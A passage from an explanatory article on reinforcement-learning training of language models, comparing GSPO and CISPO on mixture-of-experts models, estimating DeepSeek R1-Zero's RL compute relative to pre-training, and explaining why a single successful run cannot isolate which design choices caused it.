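GSPO hasn't settled the matter either, because the published comparison covers only one fairly small, already fine-tuned model. Alibaba states only that it used the method on its larger Qwen3 models. Khatri and colleagues trained Scout stably with a different method, CISPO, which limits the weight of each token's ratio but still learns from the token. On their dense 8-billion-parameter model, GSPO and CISPO both reached a higher ceiling than DAPO, so the benefit isn't limited to mixture-of-experts models. Routing replay is also still in use. *Expert-Space Exploration in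 MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries out extra experts while the model writes its responses, then replays the same routes during the update.

Anyone applying a result from a small dense model to a large mixture-of-experts model should therefore expect some failures unrelated to the idea being tested.

### How large was R1-Zero's run?

R1-Zero is still very large by total parameters, though *Ring-Zero* has passed it. It looks more modest by reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, which implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pre-training. Dividing the reinforcement-learning hours by the 2.788 million GPU-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's training gives 3.6%. Either way, DeepSeek used more than 25 times as much compute to train the base model and its assistant as it did for R1-Zero's reinforcement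 learning.

Laboratories have since moved towards using much more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite an increase of more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A run with ten times R1-Zero's compute would use about 38% as much as V3-Base's pre-training. Even the 8-billion-parameter run may have used more reinforcement-learning compute than R1-Zero did, since it took about as many GPU-hours on newer, faster chips. R1-Zero therefore can't show what happens when a developer devotes a large share of its total compute to reinforcement learning. Problems that build up slowly, such as loss of diversity, could be worse in those runs.

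R1-Zero is most dated in how narrow its training was. Its prompt allows one question and one reply. The model never ran a search, read an error message or saw the result of an action before deciding what to do next. Even in programming, DeepSeek ran the tests only after the model had finished. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to use tools and work through long tasks, where one reward may have to cover dozens of decisions and the software or website can behave differently each time. If a finding from a small mathematics model also held for R1-Zero, it would have survived a large change in size and a moderate change in subject matter, but that would be little evidence that it holds for an agent that spends hours repairing software.

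### Why one run can't isolate a cause

One successful run is enough to show that something is possible. R1-Zero showed that a model can learn long reasoning without first seeing worked examples, and that GRPO can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A failed run, like those of DeepSeek's two small models, is much weaker evidence that something is impossible.

Finding out why R1-Zero succeeded requires comparing it with runs that each differ from it in only one respect. Testing six choices this way (the clip, the KL term, the group size, the length limit, the range of questions and the base model) would take six more runs, or about 606,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $1.2 million, not counting any extra pre-training. Testing every combination of two options for each choice would take 64 runs.

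Changing one thing at a time takes less compute, but it can mislead when the effect of one choice depends on another. Khatri and colleagues found that higher numerical precision mattered a great deal in one version of the recipe they tested and hardly at all in another. If DeepSeek had dropped the KL term and seen no change, the term might still have mattered with a tighter clip.

Each comparison would also need repeats, because a three-point difference between R1-Zero and a variant could easily be chance.

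DeepSeek tested individual design choices only on small models. The large run's success shows that the combination worked, but some of the choices may have done nothing or even slight harm. Crediting any one choice means assuming that its effect on small models carried over to the large run, so citing R1-Zero to prove that such effects carry over is circular.
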